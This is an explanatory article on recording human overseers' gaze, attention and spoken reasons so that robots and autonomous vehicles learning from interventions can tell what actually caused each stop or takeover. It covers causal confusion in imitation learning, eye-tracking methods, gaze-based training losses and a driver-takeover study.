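# Recording overseers' gaze, attention and stated reasons to find out why they intervened

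## Interventions whose cause is missing from the log

Many robots, vehicles and software agents that act on their own still have a human overseer, who watches the agent and can intervene by stopping it, correcting it or taking over from it. Engineers log these interventions and train the agent on them, because they show what to do in the situations the agent handles badly. The log records what the overseer did, but rarely why.

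An overseer may halt a robot because of a shout from the next aisle, a smell of burning, or a remark a colleague made that morning, none of which the robot's cameras record. An agent that learns from the log may then attribute the stop to something else that was in view, an error called spurious attribution. Methods for recovering the cue (what the overseer reacted to) range from eye tracking to brain recording.

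### What a log holds

A bare-bones log has four entries for each time step. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, a method for learning from interventions, write them as (s, a_r, a_h, s′): the state, the robot's action, the human's action, and the state that followed. The third entry is blank whenever the overseer did nothing. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that the blanks carry information too, because an overseer who lets the robot carry on has judged that it is doing well enough. They model the decision to step in like this:

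P(intervene | s, a_h) = Φ( Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c )

Here Q is how good an action is in a given state, the expectation is over what the overseer thinks the robot is about to do, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) turns the difference into a probability. So people step in when their own action looks enough better than the robot's to justify the effort. They will more readily stop an arm rushing towards a glass jar than one rushing towards a plastic jar. The model is sensible, but every value in it depends on s, which is the same for the overseer and the learner, so it cannot represent a sound that only the overseer hears.

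*Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) uses simulated tasks and scripted users to study how to remove one person's corrections from a robot that several people have taught. Its richer log records who corrected the robot and when, the corrections themselves, the robot's own action at each one, the random seed and number of steps for each training update, and a copy of the policy (the function that picks the robot's actions) from before the update. Replaying the updates in order reproduces the final policy exactly, but the log has no field for why a person made a correction.

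Even the time at which a failure began can be uncertain. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) logged 2,823 attempts by a human operator to rescue a simulated robot arm from failures. They found the onset of a failure ambiguous even where its consequence was clear, so their annotator marked an interval, typically 10 to 40 video frames, rather than a single moment. In *OopsieRecover*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) keep a window of steps from just before each takeover, because the behaviour that prompted it should lie there. They still treat an intervention as only partial evidence of the principle behind it. Suppose a person takes over and sets a mug down upright. The recorded movement fits "keep the mug upright", but it may fit "go slower" or "come in from the left" equally well.

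### Imitation and the brake light

Imitation learning trains an agent to reproduce recorded human actions. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a function that predicts each recorded action from the observation paired with it. The function can use any feature that improves the prediction, and the fitting does not distinguish features that caused the human to act from those that were only correlated with the action.

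The standard illustration comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two neural networks learn to drive from the same human demonstrations. Network A gets an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, while network B gets the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the training data well, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on.

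In the demonstrations this rule works almost perfectly, because a human foot keeps switching the light on. Once A is driving, the light depends on A's own braking. A pedestrian steps out, the light is off, A does not brake, and so the light stays off. Causal confusion is this failure: the imitating agent relies on features that correlate with the human's action instead of on its causes. (De Haan and colleagues mostly write "causal misidentification" in their text.)

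Ordinary testing on held-out demonstrations does not catch this problem. De Haan and colleagues printed the previous action as a small number on the screen of the Atari game Pong. A network given this number predicted the moves in held-out demonstrations better than a network without it, but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from a driving study by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. A network given the car's past positions did better on held-out demonstrations than one without them, but when driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice the collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

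If an observation contains n separate features, any subset of them might be the true causes, so there are 2ⁿ candidate explanations. Recorded behaviour alone generally cannot show which one is right.

### Sensed cues and hidden cues

In the brake-light story, the pedestrian is a sensed cue, meaning that the agent's sensors captured it but the learner, Network A, credited another feature. A hidden cue is one that the sensors never captured, so it is missing from the log. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) makes much the same distinction between misleading features that the learner can observe and causes that only the expert can observe, such as honking that a driver hears but visual sensors do not detect.

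*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) retells the brake-light example with the road hazard as a hidden factor that both makes the expert brake and turns on the light. That reading is right if the camera missed the hazard, and de Haan's is right if the camera captured it. The story alone fits both, so identifying the kind of cue involved requires checking what the sensors recorded.

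The distinction determines what better learning can achieve. When the cue is sensed, a correct rule is available, and learners differ in whether they find it. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Listening Becomes Easier* for current vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained several models on two simulated tasks, each with its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. A model that had learned the tasks properly would still follow the instruction, but some models went by the camera angle and carried out the wrong task. The small model SmolVLA never did so, while a variant with the same design but a different pretrained vision-language component often did, even though all the models had the same data.

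With a hidden cue no learner can do this. If the overseer acts on the cue alone, the best that behaviour cloning can reach is

P(action | observation) = Σ P(action | cue) × P(cue | observation),

where the sum runs over the possible values of the cue. The second factor is a guess at the cue from its usual company. More data makes the guess more precise, but it remains a guess.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) describes an experiment in which a two-armed robot had to use its nearer hand to pick up a block that lay outside its initial view. When the human operator stood in the room, saw the block and reached straight for it, the trained robot later chose the correct arm in 50% of 30 trials, which is chance. When the operator made the robot lean over and look before choosing an arm, the trained robot was right every time. In a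 third arrangement, the operator saw only what the robot saw but already knew where the block was, and the robot's accuracy was 53%. So a cue can be hidden even when the human and robot share a view, because the human may be remembering it.

Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, which used small wheeled robots that clear boxes from a floor. The robots did substantially better when their human operator had seen only the onboard camera's view than when the operator had watched the whole scene directly.

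Both teams studied demonstrations, in which a person controls the robot throughout, rather than brief interventions. Their reasoning should also apply to interventions, since the learner receives the same kind of observation-action pairs. Their remedy of limiting the human to what the robot can sense gives cleaner data but suits interventions less well, because much of an overseer's value lies in noticing what the robot cannot.

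### A warehouse robot without a microphone

In an invented example, the hidden cue is a forklift horn. A warehouse robot with no microphone approaches the ends of aisles 1,000 times. The horn sounds on 100 of these approaches, and the overseer stops the robot on those 100 and no others. The robot's camera picks up a yellow sign on 80 of the 100 approaches with a horn and on 120 of the other 900.

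| | Horn, robot stopped | No horn, not stopped | Total | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in view | 80 | 120 | 200 | 40% |
| No sign | 20 | 780 | 800 | 2.5% |

The set-up is plausible. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires forklift drivers to slow down and sound the horn at cross aisles and wherever something blocks their view. A warehouse that hangs its signs at the same blind corners will create this sort of correlation unintentionally. Keith and La's *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) lists cameras, accelerometers, gyroscopes and lidar (laser ranging) as the typical sensors, and its descriptions of eight commercial robots or product lines mention no microphone. Road vehicles have a similar gap. According to *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026), learning-based vehicles largely do not perceive sirens from out-of-sight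 vehicles or shouted warnings.

The overseer here follows a consistent rule but looks erratic in the log. Of 200 approaches with a sign, the overseer stopped the robot on 80 and let it go on 120, and the log shows no reason for the difference. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) describes this effect in people who teleoperate robot hands. Their demonstrations can be consistent to them but look inconsistent to the learner.

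Stops are 16 times as common with a sign as without one, so the learner associates stops with signs. How the robot then behaves depends on how its designers turn 40% and 2.5% into actions. If they maximise the number of correct predictions, the robot never stops, because even at a sign "carry on" is right 60% of the time. That robot would score 90% on the log but miss every horn. If they count a missed stop as between 1.5 and 39 times as bad as a needless one, the robot stops at every sign and nowhere else. It then halts for 80 of the 100 horns and makes 120 needless stops, which is a poor result but one that someone might accept.

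Suppose the warehouse then moves the signs, while the danger and what the overseer would do stay the same. The signs are still in view on 200 approaches in 1,000, but no more often where horns sound than elsewhere. Only 20 of the 100 horns now coincide with a sign. The robot that stops at every sign halts for those 20, drives on through the other 80, and makes 180 needless stops. A robot that stops at random with the learned probabilities, 40% and 2.5%, would have stopped for about 32 horns under the old layout and stops for 10 under the new one. It would do as well if it ignored its camera and stopped at random on one approach in ten.

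*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a similar failure in simulation. A legged robot learns to cross a windy maze from an expert that knows which way the robot is facing. The learner instead gets a compass that the wind disturbs. Learners that rely on the compass turn into walls when the wind changes direction, while those that ignore it manage with position, joint angles and velocities. The warehouse robot has no other input it could use to decide when to stop if it ignored the sign. Adding the horn to the log afterwards would expose the error, but the robot still couldn't hear the horn.

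### Four ways to look for the cue

One way to find the missing cause is to record where the overseer looks. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) argues that asking an expert at every step what mattered is too much work, whereas an eye tracker can record their natural gaze without extra effort from them. Other researchers do ask for reasons, in speech during the task, in written corrections, or in labels that someone adds later. A smaller group measures bodily signals, mainly the brain's response to seeing an error. Others infer the cue without recording the person, by computation on the log or by experiments with the agent, as de Haan and colleagues did.

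Many researchers combine records of the overseer's gaze or stated reasons with other methods. Banayeeanzade and colleagues added gaze to OREO, a method that randomly hides whole objects from the learner during training, and got better results. Bahety and colleagues have the overseer describe each correction in words. A vision-language model then proposes a rule that would explain the correction, and their system checks the rule against every recorded correction of the same type. The rules can refer only to objects and places that the system can locate in the robot's images, so the system couldn't use a reason like "I heard a horn", even if it were true.

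## The case for recording where overseers look

People see fine detail only in the central one or two degrees of their visual field, about the width of a finger at arm's length, so they have to point their eyes at something to see it clearly. An eye tracker can therefore show a learner which part of a scene the person was using. Camera images do not show this, because a camera records the whole scene at one resolution.

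*AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the benefit of recording gaze with an example from Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine. Two identical-looking enemies are on screen, one to the left of the submarine and one above it. The player moves left when looking at the left-hand enemy and up when looking at the upper one. A learner can predict the move from the image and the gaze together, but not from the image alone.

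### Looking at what the task needs

Much of the evidence that people look at what they need comes from everyday tasks. *Real-world visual search goes beyond eye movements* describes a classic experiment by Yarbus, who tracked people's eyes while they answered different questions about an image. Their eye movements changed drastically with the question. *The Statistics of Eye Movements and Binocular Disparities during VR Gaming* summarises two later studies. In one, people making tea directed nearly all their fixations, the short periods when the eyes rest on one place, at objects they were handling or would soon handle. In the other, walkers looked almost entirely at places where they were about to put their feet.

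Overseeing an unreliable robot lacks the familiar order of steps that making tea has. *Just-in-time* (Keshava, Nosrat Nezami and colleagues, 2024) studied a less familiar task, in which people had to sort objects on a life-size virtual shelf and plan their moves as they went. Their gaze was still closely tied to the sequence of their actions.

Different people doing the same task also direct their gaze in similar ways. *Gaze Strategies in Driving* describes the patterns as remarkably regular, both within and across people. Some differences between people remain, however. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to predict the gaze of individual Atari players, and the predictions had an average correlation of 0.478 with the same player's gaze and 0.387 with another player's.

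All these people were performing actions themselves, whereas an overseer mostly watches. The training methods described below were also developed with demonstrations rather than interventions. Perhaps the closest any of that work came to oversight was an experiment in *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), in which participants watched simulated robot demonstrations on a screen while an eye tracker followed their gaze. It seems likely that an overseer who stops a robot because of something visible has usually looked at that thing first, but these studies do not test this.

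Banayeeanzade and colleagues call gaze "freely available" because people use it anyway. But to record it, they told participants to look only at the monitor and discarded any episode in which a participant got distracted or performed poorly. An overseer on a long shift will also look at colleagues, a phone and the clock, and someone would have to separate those glances from the useful ones.

### How an eye tracker works

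Most eye trackers are video cameras that film the eye under infrared light. *RELAY* explains that the pupil usually appears dark, because little of the light that enters it comes back out, while the cornea (the eye's clear front surface) reflects a bright spot. The software finds the centre of the pupil and the bright spot in each frame, and works out the direction of gaze from their relative positions.

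The conversion differs from person to person because eyes differ in shape and size. Each user therefore calibrates the tracker by looking at one to thirteen markers in known positions, depending on the system. The user can then look at more markers, and the tracker's error is the average distance between these and the estimated gaze points.

Manufacturers give this error in degrees of visual angle. *Eye tracker calibration* (Hooge, Hessels and colleagues, 2024) compared the published figures for 15 trackers. Accuracy, meaning how close the estimate is to the true gaze point, ranged from 0.3 to 0.75 degrees. Precision, meaning how little the estimates scatter while the eye is still, ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 degrees. The two were unrelated, so a tracker with a very steady signal may still be inaccurate.

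Eye trackers can record an eye movement that did not happen, because the centre of the pupil shifts when the pupil widens or narrows. Hooge and colleagues measured this in three experienced participants by switching a screen between white and black, and the largest false shifts were between 1.5 and 3 degrees. Even during ordinary calibration, the effect added as much as half a degree of error. Overseers who work in changing light, for example in a vehicle, are probably more affected than people in a laboratory.

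An eye-tracking error of half a degree is small enough for many purposes. Zhang and colleagues had an average error of 0.44 degrees, or about 6 millimetres on a screen 79 centimetres from the player's eyes. Their networks received the game as an image of 84 by 84 pixels, so the error was roughly one pixel. At a distance of 10 metres, half a degree is about 9 centimetres. That is accurate enough to tell whether someone is looking at a forklift or a sign on the wall, but not which of two small parts lying side by side they are looking at.

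Trackers also differ in how often they take a reading, from about 50 to 2,000 times per second according to *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics*. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 readings per second, and Pani and colleagues took 300. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025) also divides set-ups by how far the head can move. Some need a chin rest, some let the head move within a limited space in front of the device, and others leave it free. An overseer at a desk could use the second type, but one who walks around the warehouse would need the third.

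Another difficulty is that the tracker measures where someone looks in the room or on a screen, while the learner needs a position in the robot's camera image. Pani and colleagues avoid most of this problem by having operators control the robot through its camera feed, on a screen fitted with an eye tracker. The operator sees one of three camera views at a time, but the robot's model uses all three. Their system therefore uses depth measurements to find the point in space the operator was looking at, projects that point into the other two views, and corrects the result by matching visual details between images.

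Pani and colleagues checked 300 frames by hand. The corrected gaze points were off by an average of 1.36 patches, the small tiles into which the model divides each image, compared with 2.57 patches for geometry alone. On five representative tasks, the transfer succeeded for 79.4% of points in the left wrist camera's view and 71.0% in the right's. When the transfer fails, the system uses the centre of the image, so about 21% of the left camera's gaze points and 29% of the right's were default values.

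### From gaze points to a gaze mask

A gaze point is a pair of coordinates. To use it with images, researchers turn it into a gaze mask, an image-sized map that is bright where the person looked. The simplest method is to centre a Gaussian (a smooth, round bump) on the gaze point. Zhang and colleagues use a standard deviation of one degree.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues add the gaze points from nearby frames. For frame i, the mask in their method GABRIL is

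ḡᵢ = Σ α^|j| · N( [xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ], γ² β^(−2|j|) I ), summed over j from −k to k.

N is a Gaussian centred on the gaze point j frames away, and I is the identity matrix, which makes the Gaussian round. The number γ sets its width. Both α and β are below 1; α dims the Gaussians from more distant frames, and β widens them. The result is rescaled from 0 to 1. For Atari games, Banayeeanzade and colleagues set α to 0.7, β to 0.99 and γ to 15, so a gaze point three frames away has about a third of the weight of the current one (0.7³ ≈ 0.34) and its Gaussian is only 3% wider.

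The sum of gaze across frames includes past gaze because people remember what they have just looked at and act on it, and future gaze because the eyes often move to something that is about to matter. The system can use future gaze because it trains after the recording is complete. Summing also gives more weight to fixations, which last for several frames, than to saccades, the quick jumps between them.

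Past gaze is especially relevant to interventions. Zhang and colleagues put the average human response time at 250 milliseconds and note that an action may depend on images and gaze from several hundred milliseconds earlier. They dealt with this by making each game wait until the player pressed a key, but an overseer cannot pause a moving robot to think. Future gaze may be less useful, because someone who has just stopped a robot may look down at the controls or over at the next robot, and the mask would then highlight something unrelated to the stop.

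### Gaze as part of the input

AGIL, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses two networks. A gaze network learns to predict the player's gaze from four successive frames and the motion between them. A policy network, which chooses the action, has two channels. One receives the current frame, and the other receives the same frame multiplied pixel by pixel by the predicted gaze map, which darkens everything the player would probably have ignored. The policy network averages the outputs of the two channels before choosing an action. AGIL includes the unmasked channel because a player may be using something they saw earlier and remembered.

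Zhang and colleagues use predicted gaze for the mask even in training, because a recorded gaze point is a single, noisy location, whereas a prediction can spread over several objects. AGIL also needs predicted gaze when the agent plays alone, because there is no human to track. In the Seaquest log, recorded gaze shows which of the two enemies the player has chosen, but without a player, the gaze network can only estimate from the game's recent frames which one a player would choose.

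Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, object to feeding in the gaze map as an extra image. Most of the map is close to zero, so the extra capacity goes largely to waste. They use gaze to modify a standard training technique called dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations (the network's internal signals) to zero so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. In ordinary dropout every activation has the same chance of being dropped. In gaze-modulated dropout, or GMD, the chance of keeping one depends on the gaze map G at that place:

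K(x, y) = (1 − p) + p · G(x, y),

where G runs from 0 to 1 and p is the highest chance of being dropped. Chen and colleagues chose p = 0.7. An activation at the brightest point of the gaze map always survives, while one in a region that nobody looked at survives 30% of the time. They apply this after the first two layers of a driving network.

GMD also needs a gaze map while the trained network is driving. A second network, which Chen and colleagues trained on about 3,500 images with recorded gaze, predicts this map. Randomly dropping activations would make the steering jittery, so the driving network multiplies each one by K instead, which reduces signals from unwatched regions to 30% strength. The follow-up paper *Utilizing Eye Gaze to Enhance the Generalization of Imitation Networks* (2019) describes both GMD and a version that stacks a gaze-weighted image on top of the original.

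To check how much the gaze map adds, Chen and colleagues also tried a single bump fixed at the centre of the image, since their drivers mostly looked at the middle of the screen. On five simulated tracks, this bump had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.80 with the recorded gaze maps, compared with 0.81 to 0.87 for the predicted maps. The bump did much worse than the predicted maps on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another standard measure. Still, a good part of the gaze data from these highways showed that the drivers were looking ahead.

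In *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*, Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026) use predicted gaze to filter facts instead of pixels. Their system turns an Atari frame into statements such as close(player, enemy), each with a probability. It multiplies each probability by a score for how much of the predicted gaze falls on the objects involved, and one well-watched object is enough for a high score. This makes the effect of gaze easy to inspect, but a statement's probability falls to zero if none of its objects attracts any predicted gaze, even if the player noticed them a moment earlier.

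### Gaze as a training target

Other methods use gaze only in training, by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The trained agent then runs on its ordinary inputs, without a gaze map. Researchers call gaze data used this way privileged information because it is available only during training.

Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, took their demonstrations from *Atari-HEAD* (2019), a collection of 117 hours of Atari play with simultaneous eye tracking. Their coverage-based gaze loss, CGL, compares a gaze map g with a map f of where the network's last convolutional layer (a layer that still preserves positions in the image) is most active. Both maps are scaled to sum to 1:

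CGL(g, f) = Σ g(x, y) · log[ (g(x, y) + ε) / (f(x, y) + ε) ].

This is the KL divergence between the two maps, with a tiny constant ε to avoid division by zero. For behaviour cloning, the full loss is

L = −(1 − w) · log π(a | s) + w · CGL(g, f),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to the human's recorded action and w is the weight on gaze.

Where nobody looked, g is zero and so is that part of the sum. The loss therefore penalises the network for missing a place where the person looked, but has no separate penalty for activity elsewhere. Saran and colleagues chose this because they think that looking at something is enough to show it matters, but that things can matter without being looked at. People can also attend to things without looking directly at them, or use what they remember. Saran and colleagues also examined an agent that had learned to play Breakout very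 well without human data, and found that it relied on more of the screen than human gaze covered.

The penalty is slightly less one-sided than they describe. Because f must sum to 1, any activity elsewhere reduces the share left for the places where the person looked. If those places get a share q of the total, spread in the same proportions as the gaze, CGL equals −log q, which is about 0.1 when q is 90%, 0.7 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%. The penalty for extra activity is therefore small compared with the penalty for missing the watched region. In the brake-light example, a network trained this way could keep half its activity on the dashboard light with only a modest penalty, provided the other half was on the pedestrian. CGL makes the network more likely to represent the right feature, but it does not remove the wrong one.

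GABRIL is stricter. Its gaze loss is the average squared difference between the network's activation map and the gaze mask:

L_GP = (1 / NM) · Σ ‖ φ(ψ(oᵢ)) − gᵢ ‖².

Here oᵢ is the image, ψ is the encoder (the part of the network that processes the image), N is the number of images and M is the number of pixels in each mask. The function φ takes the absolute values of the encoder's activations, averages them over channels, scales the result to sum to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image. The full loss is L = L_BC + λ · L_GP, where L_BC is the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss.

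GABRIL penalizes squared difference in both directions, so it pushes activity up where the person looked and down everywhere else. This acts more directly against the dashboard light, but it also discourages the network from using anything the person took in without looking at it. The strength of this effect depends on λ, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues set to 10 for Atari and 0.0001 for a driving simulator. Saran and colleagues likewise list the need to tune the balance between the two parts of the loss as a limitation of CGL.

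GazeAct applies the idea to vision-language-action models, which already compute how much weight each image patch gets in light of the written instruction. Pani and colleagues take this attention from the last layer that combines vision and language:

S = softmax( Q Kᵀ / √d ).

Q is a set of numbers derived from the instruction, K holds a similar set for each patch, and d is the length of these sets. The softmax function turns the matches between them into shares that sum to 1. The system pools recorded gaze over the same patches to give a distribution G, and training minimises

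L = L_action + λ · KL(G ‖ S).

G comes first in the divergence, as g does in CGL, so here too the penalty is largest when the model neglects a patch that the operator looked at. Pani and colleagues present gaze as a gentle guide rather than a target to copy exactly. Of the three weights they report, the smallest, λ = 0.001, worked best, while λ = 10 was worse than using no gaze.

### What GABRIL's proof requires

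Banayeeanzade and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why gaze should help with causal confusion. They divide the factors behind an observation into causal factors s, which a good decision depends on, and confounders t, which may merely accompany the decision. For a driver, the traffic light belongs to s and the brake light on the dashboard to t. A policy is robust if its action probabilities depend only on the causal factors.

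Their Assumption 1 is that the expert's gaze already has this property:

P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′)) for any s, t and t′.

The do operator means that someone sets the factors deliberately rather than waiting for them to occur together. In the driving example, the driver's eyes would move the same way whether or not anyone switched on the dashboard light.

According to Proposition 1, the policy is robust if this assumption holds and gaze is an invertible function of the encoder's output, g = φ(ψ(o)). Since φ is invertible, the encoder's output can be recovered from gaze as ψ(o) = φ⁻¹(g). The policy chooses its action by applying a function f to that output, so the action is f(φ⁻¹(g)), which depends only on gaze. Changing the confounders does not change the probabilities of gaze, so it cannot change those of the action.

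Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge how far this is from practice. Even an expert may get distracted by a confounder, in which case the assumption fails. Robustness is also not enough, because an agent that always does the same thing is perfectly robust but useless. An encoder that held only what is needed to predict gaze would discard other information that the agent needs to act well. They therefore want the encoder to hold more than that, which makes φ non-invertible, so the proposition motivates their method but does not apply to the network they train.

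GABRIL does not address confusion over time, where an agent learns to repeat its previous action. Gaze may also be difficult to record cleanly when the expert works in an open environment.

The condition g = φ(ψ(o)) also rules out many hidden cues, because it requires gaze to be a function of what the agent's sensors captured. In the warehouse example, the overseer may look towards a blind corner when they hear the horn and elsewhere when they don't, while the robot's camera image is the same both times. No function of that image could give both gaze points.

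### Attention maps without an eye tracker

An alternative is to ask people to mark what matters. *ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024) had an annotator click on the parts of a 256-by-256-pixel image that seemed relevant to the task. The software places a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 pixels around each click, and the result looks much like a gaze mask.

People need to click on only a few images. For each task on a real robot arm, Liang and colleagues annotated 10 randomly chosen frames, then trained a network to predict maps for the rest of a dataset of around 10,000 steps. The clicks added information that a general model of eye-catching objects lacked. That model, trained on more than 10,000 other images, reliably picked out the robot arm but missed the drawer handle and the goal location.

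ViSaRL gives the policy the map as an input alongside the camera image. Like AGIL and GMD, the full version needs a predicted map while the robot is operating, but Liang and colleagues also tested a version that uses maps only while training the image encoder.

Clicks record what someone judges to be relevant in a still image, whereas an eye tracker records what the person looked at during the task. If overseers annotated their own interventions by clicking, the clicks would be closer to a stated reason than to a measurement. Clicks on separate frames also do not show the order in which things drew attention. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that clicking could become tedious for more complex tasks or for video, and suggest eye tracking as one replacement.

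Another option is to predict gaze using data from other people. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) takes a model trained on the gaze of people performing tasks, uses it to predict where a person would look in short sequences of images, and trains the robot's attention on those predictions. The predictions can show what people usually look at while handling objects, but not what a particular overseer noticed just before stopping the robot.

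## The case for having overseers say why as they act

Gaze can only point to visible things, but an overseer can briefly mention a sound, a memory or a preference, such as a dislike of how fast a robot arm is moving. Speech can also clarify why an overseer looked at something. An overseer who looks at a stack of boxes just before stopping a forklift may think the stack is leaning, or that the forklift is too close to it.

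Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) make this argument about steering corrections in *QuickLAP*. Someone who nudges the wheel near a construction zone could be trying to avoid the cones or to change lanes, and saying "Stay far from the cones!" makes clear which. When their system learned from such remarks as well as from the corrections, its error in estimating people's preferences fell by over 70%.

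People who review a recording afterwards can't always tell why an overseer intervened. For *FLUID* (2026), annotators studied human instructors who watched through a shared camera view as someone did a task and stepped in to help. The annotators linked each intervention to the remark, action or state that had triggered it, but set aside interventions that relied on knowledge from outside the camera view, the conversation and the task. The instructors could have explained these hidden-cue interventions at the time.

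People who teach robots seem to volunteer useful information when they talk. In *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2023), participants spoke aloud while moving a robot arm by hand. They mentioned their goals, how carefully the robot should make a particular movement, and obstacles to avoid. *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots* (2022) notes that robot-learning methods typically ignore this speech and use only the teacher's actions and the state of the environment.

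### What people can report

The best-known theory of when to trust such statements comes from the psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*. In their model, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, which holds only about four familiar items. They cannot report steps that never entered it, such as how they recognised a face. If someone asks about those steps, they may work out a plausible answer and sincerely believe it, which psychologists call confabulation.

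Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbal report:

- **Level 1:** people say something that is already in words, such as an intermediate result in mental arithmetic.
- **Level 2:** they put an image or another non-verbal thought into words, which takes time but leaves the thought as it was.
- **Level 3:** they select or produce information that they might not otherwise have attended to. Requests for reasons usually belong here. So does commentary driving, in which drivers report every hazard they notice.

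In the think-aloud method, people say their thoughts during a task without stopping to explain them, which keeps their reports within Levels 1 and 2. Ericsson and Simon predicted that this would at most slow people down, whereas Level 3 reports could change how they think. They cite an experiment by Karpf, who had 40 people think aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters. These people solved about as many problems as 20 others who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith instead made people give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Those people found shorter solutions and then did much better on a harder version.

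Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the prediction on a larger scale. They combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. But describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance, and all kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

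Ericsson was testing his own theory here, but Double and Birney reach a similar view in their 2019 review, *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, though they caution that the effect may depend on the task. In one experiment they describe, older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test based on visual patterns, for reasons that are still unclear.

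These results are only partly reassuring about overseers. In most of the experiments Ericsson and Simon reviewed, researchers told people to take their time, but an overseer may have only half a second to stop a robot. A method that leaves accuracy unchanged but slows people down could still cause a collision.

The forklift horn is also an awkward case for the theory, because Ericsson and Simon expected people to give less complete accounts of interruptions, including loud noises. An overseer would probably still report the horn, since it would have their attention, but they may be vague about what happened just before. Practice could also make reports sparser. As a skill becomes automatic, its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory, so the most experienced overseers may have the least to say. If an overseer doesn't mention a horn, that is only weak evidence that there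 was none.

### Drivers' reasons in the Porsche study

In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) collected drivers' reasons for taking over on public roads in Germany. Porsche employees who already knew the company's speed-control system used it on their daily commute for a week. The system followed speed limits, slowed for bends and roundabouts, and kept its distance from the car in front. Drivers steered and dealt with red lights and with other traffic at junctions, because the system did not respond to either.

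After each takeover, drivers handed control back to the system and recorded a voice note on a phone mounted in the car. They described what they had done, the situation, their reason and, if the reason was a preference, what they had wanted the car to do instead. The researchers converted the notes into labels by hand and attached each label to the stretch of vehicle data in which the driver had been in control, rather than to the later moment when the driver spoke. When one driver pressed the accelerator after the car slowed for a bend, the labels were "gas pedal", "curve", "personal preference" and "higher speed wanted".

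The final data cover 17 drivers, 4,334 km and 3,335 annotations, or about one takeover every 1.7 minutes. Some annotations do not come from speech. When a note was missing or incomplete, the researchers filled in the reason if the vehicle data made it obvious, and otherwise wrote "unknown". They started with 26 participants and dropped nine, partly because of the quality of the annotations.

Some drivers intervened much more than others, so Schwager and colleagues also calculated the shares with each driver weighted equally. On that basis, 53.7% of takeovers were due to personal preference, 27.7% to traffic the system does not handle, and 12.3% to wrong input data. Most of the rest were accidental or unexplained.

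Their more detailed breakdown gives a rough idea of how many takeovers turned on something that the system had failed to perceive, or had perceived wrongly:

| What the driver reacted to | Calculation | Share of all takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Having to give way | 47.2% of 27.7% | 13.1% |
| A red light | 24.7% of 27.7% | 6.8% |
| An error about the vehicle ahead | given directly | 7.0% |
| A wrong speed limit or other map error | given directly | 5.3% |
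| Total | | 32.2% |

The share is about a third. The percentages for giving way and red lights may come from the raw counts, but using raw counts throughout gives a similar total, 29%. Not all of these were strictly hidden cues, because the car's camera may well have had the red lights in view. But the researchers' log contained signals from the car's internal data network and no video of the road, so a learner with only that log would lack many of these causes.

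Preferences are missing from the log because no sensor measures whether a driver finds the car annoyingly slow in a bend. A learner could infer some preferences from repeated behaviour, but only if it analysed each driver's data separately. Six of the 17 drivers made over 80% of the takeovers intended to delay slowing down for a lower speed limit, while most of the others seemed content with the system's timing.

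Vehicle data alone could not have sorted all these cases. A driver might press the accelerator because the car is taking a bend too slowly for their taste, or because it has mistaken a parked car for traffic ahead and is slowing down. A driver might brake before a roundabout because another car is coming, or because they like to approach more gently. Schwager and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), who used recorded data to group 739 takeovers by Tesla and Cadillac drivers. Their categories (normal, braking, accelerating and evasive) describe what drivers did but not why.

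The voice notes also had limits. Drivers could tell that the car had the wrong speed limit, but the researchers often could not tell whether the map or the sign recognition was at fault. Drivers knew they would have to explain every takeover, which may have changed when they intervened, and the study had no comparison group that gave no explanations. The study also did not check whether the stated reasons were the real causes.

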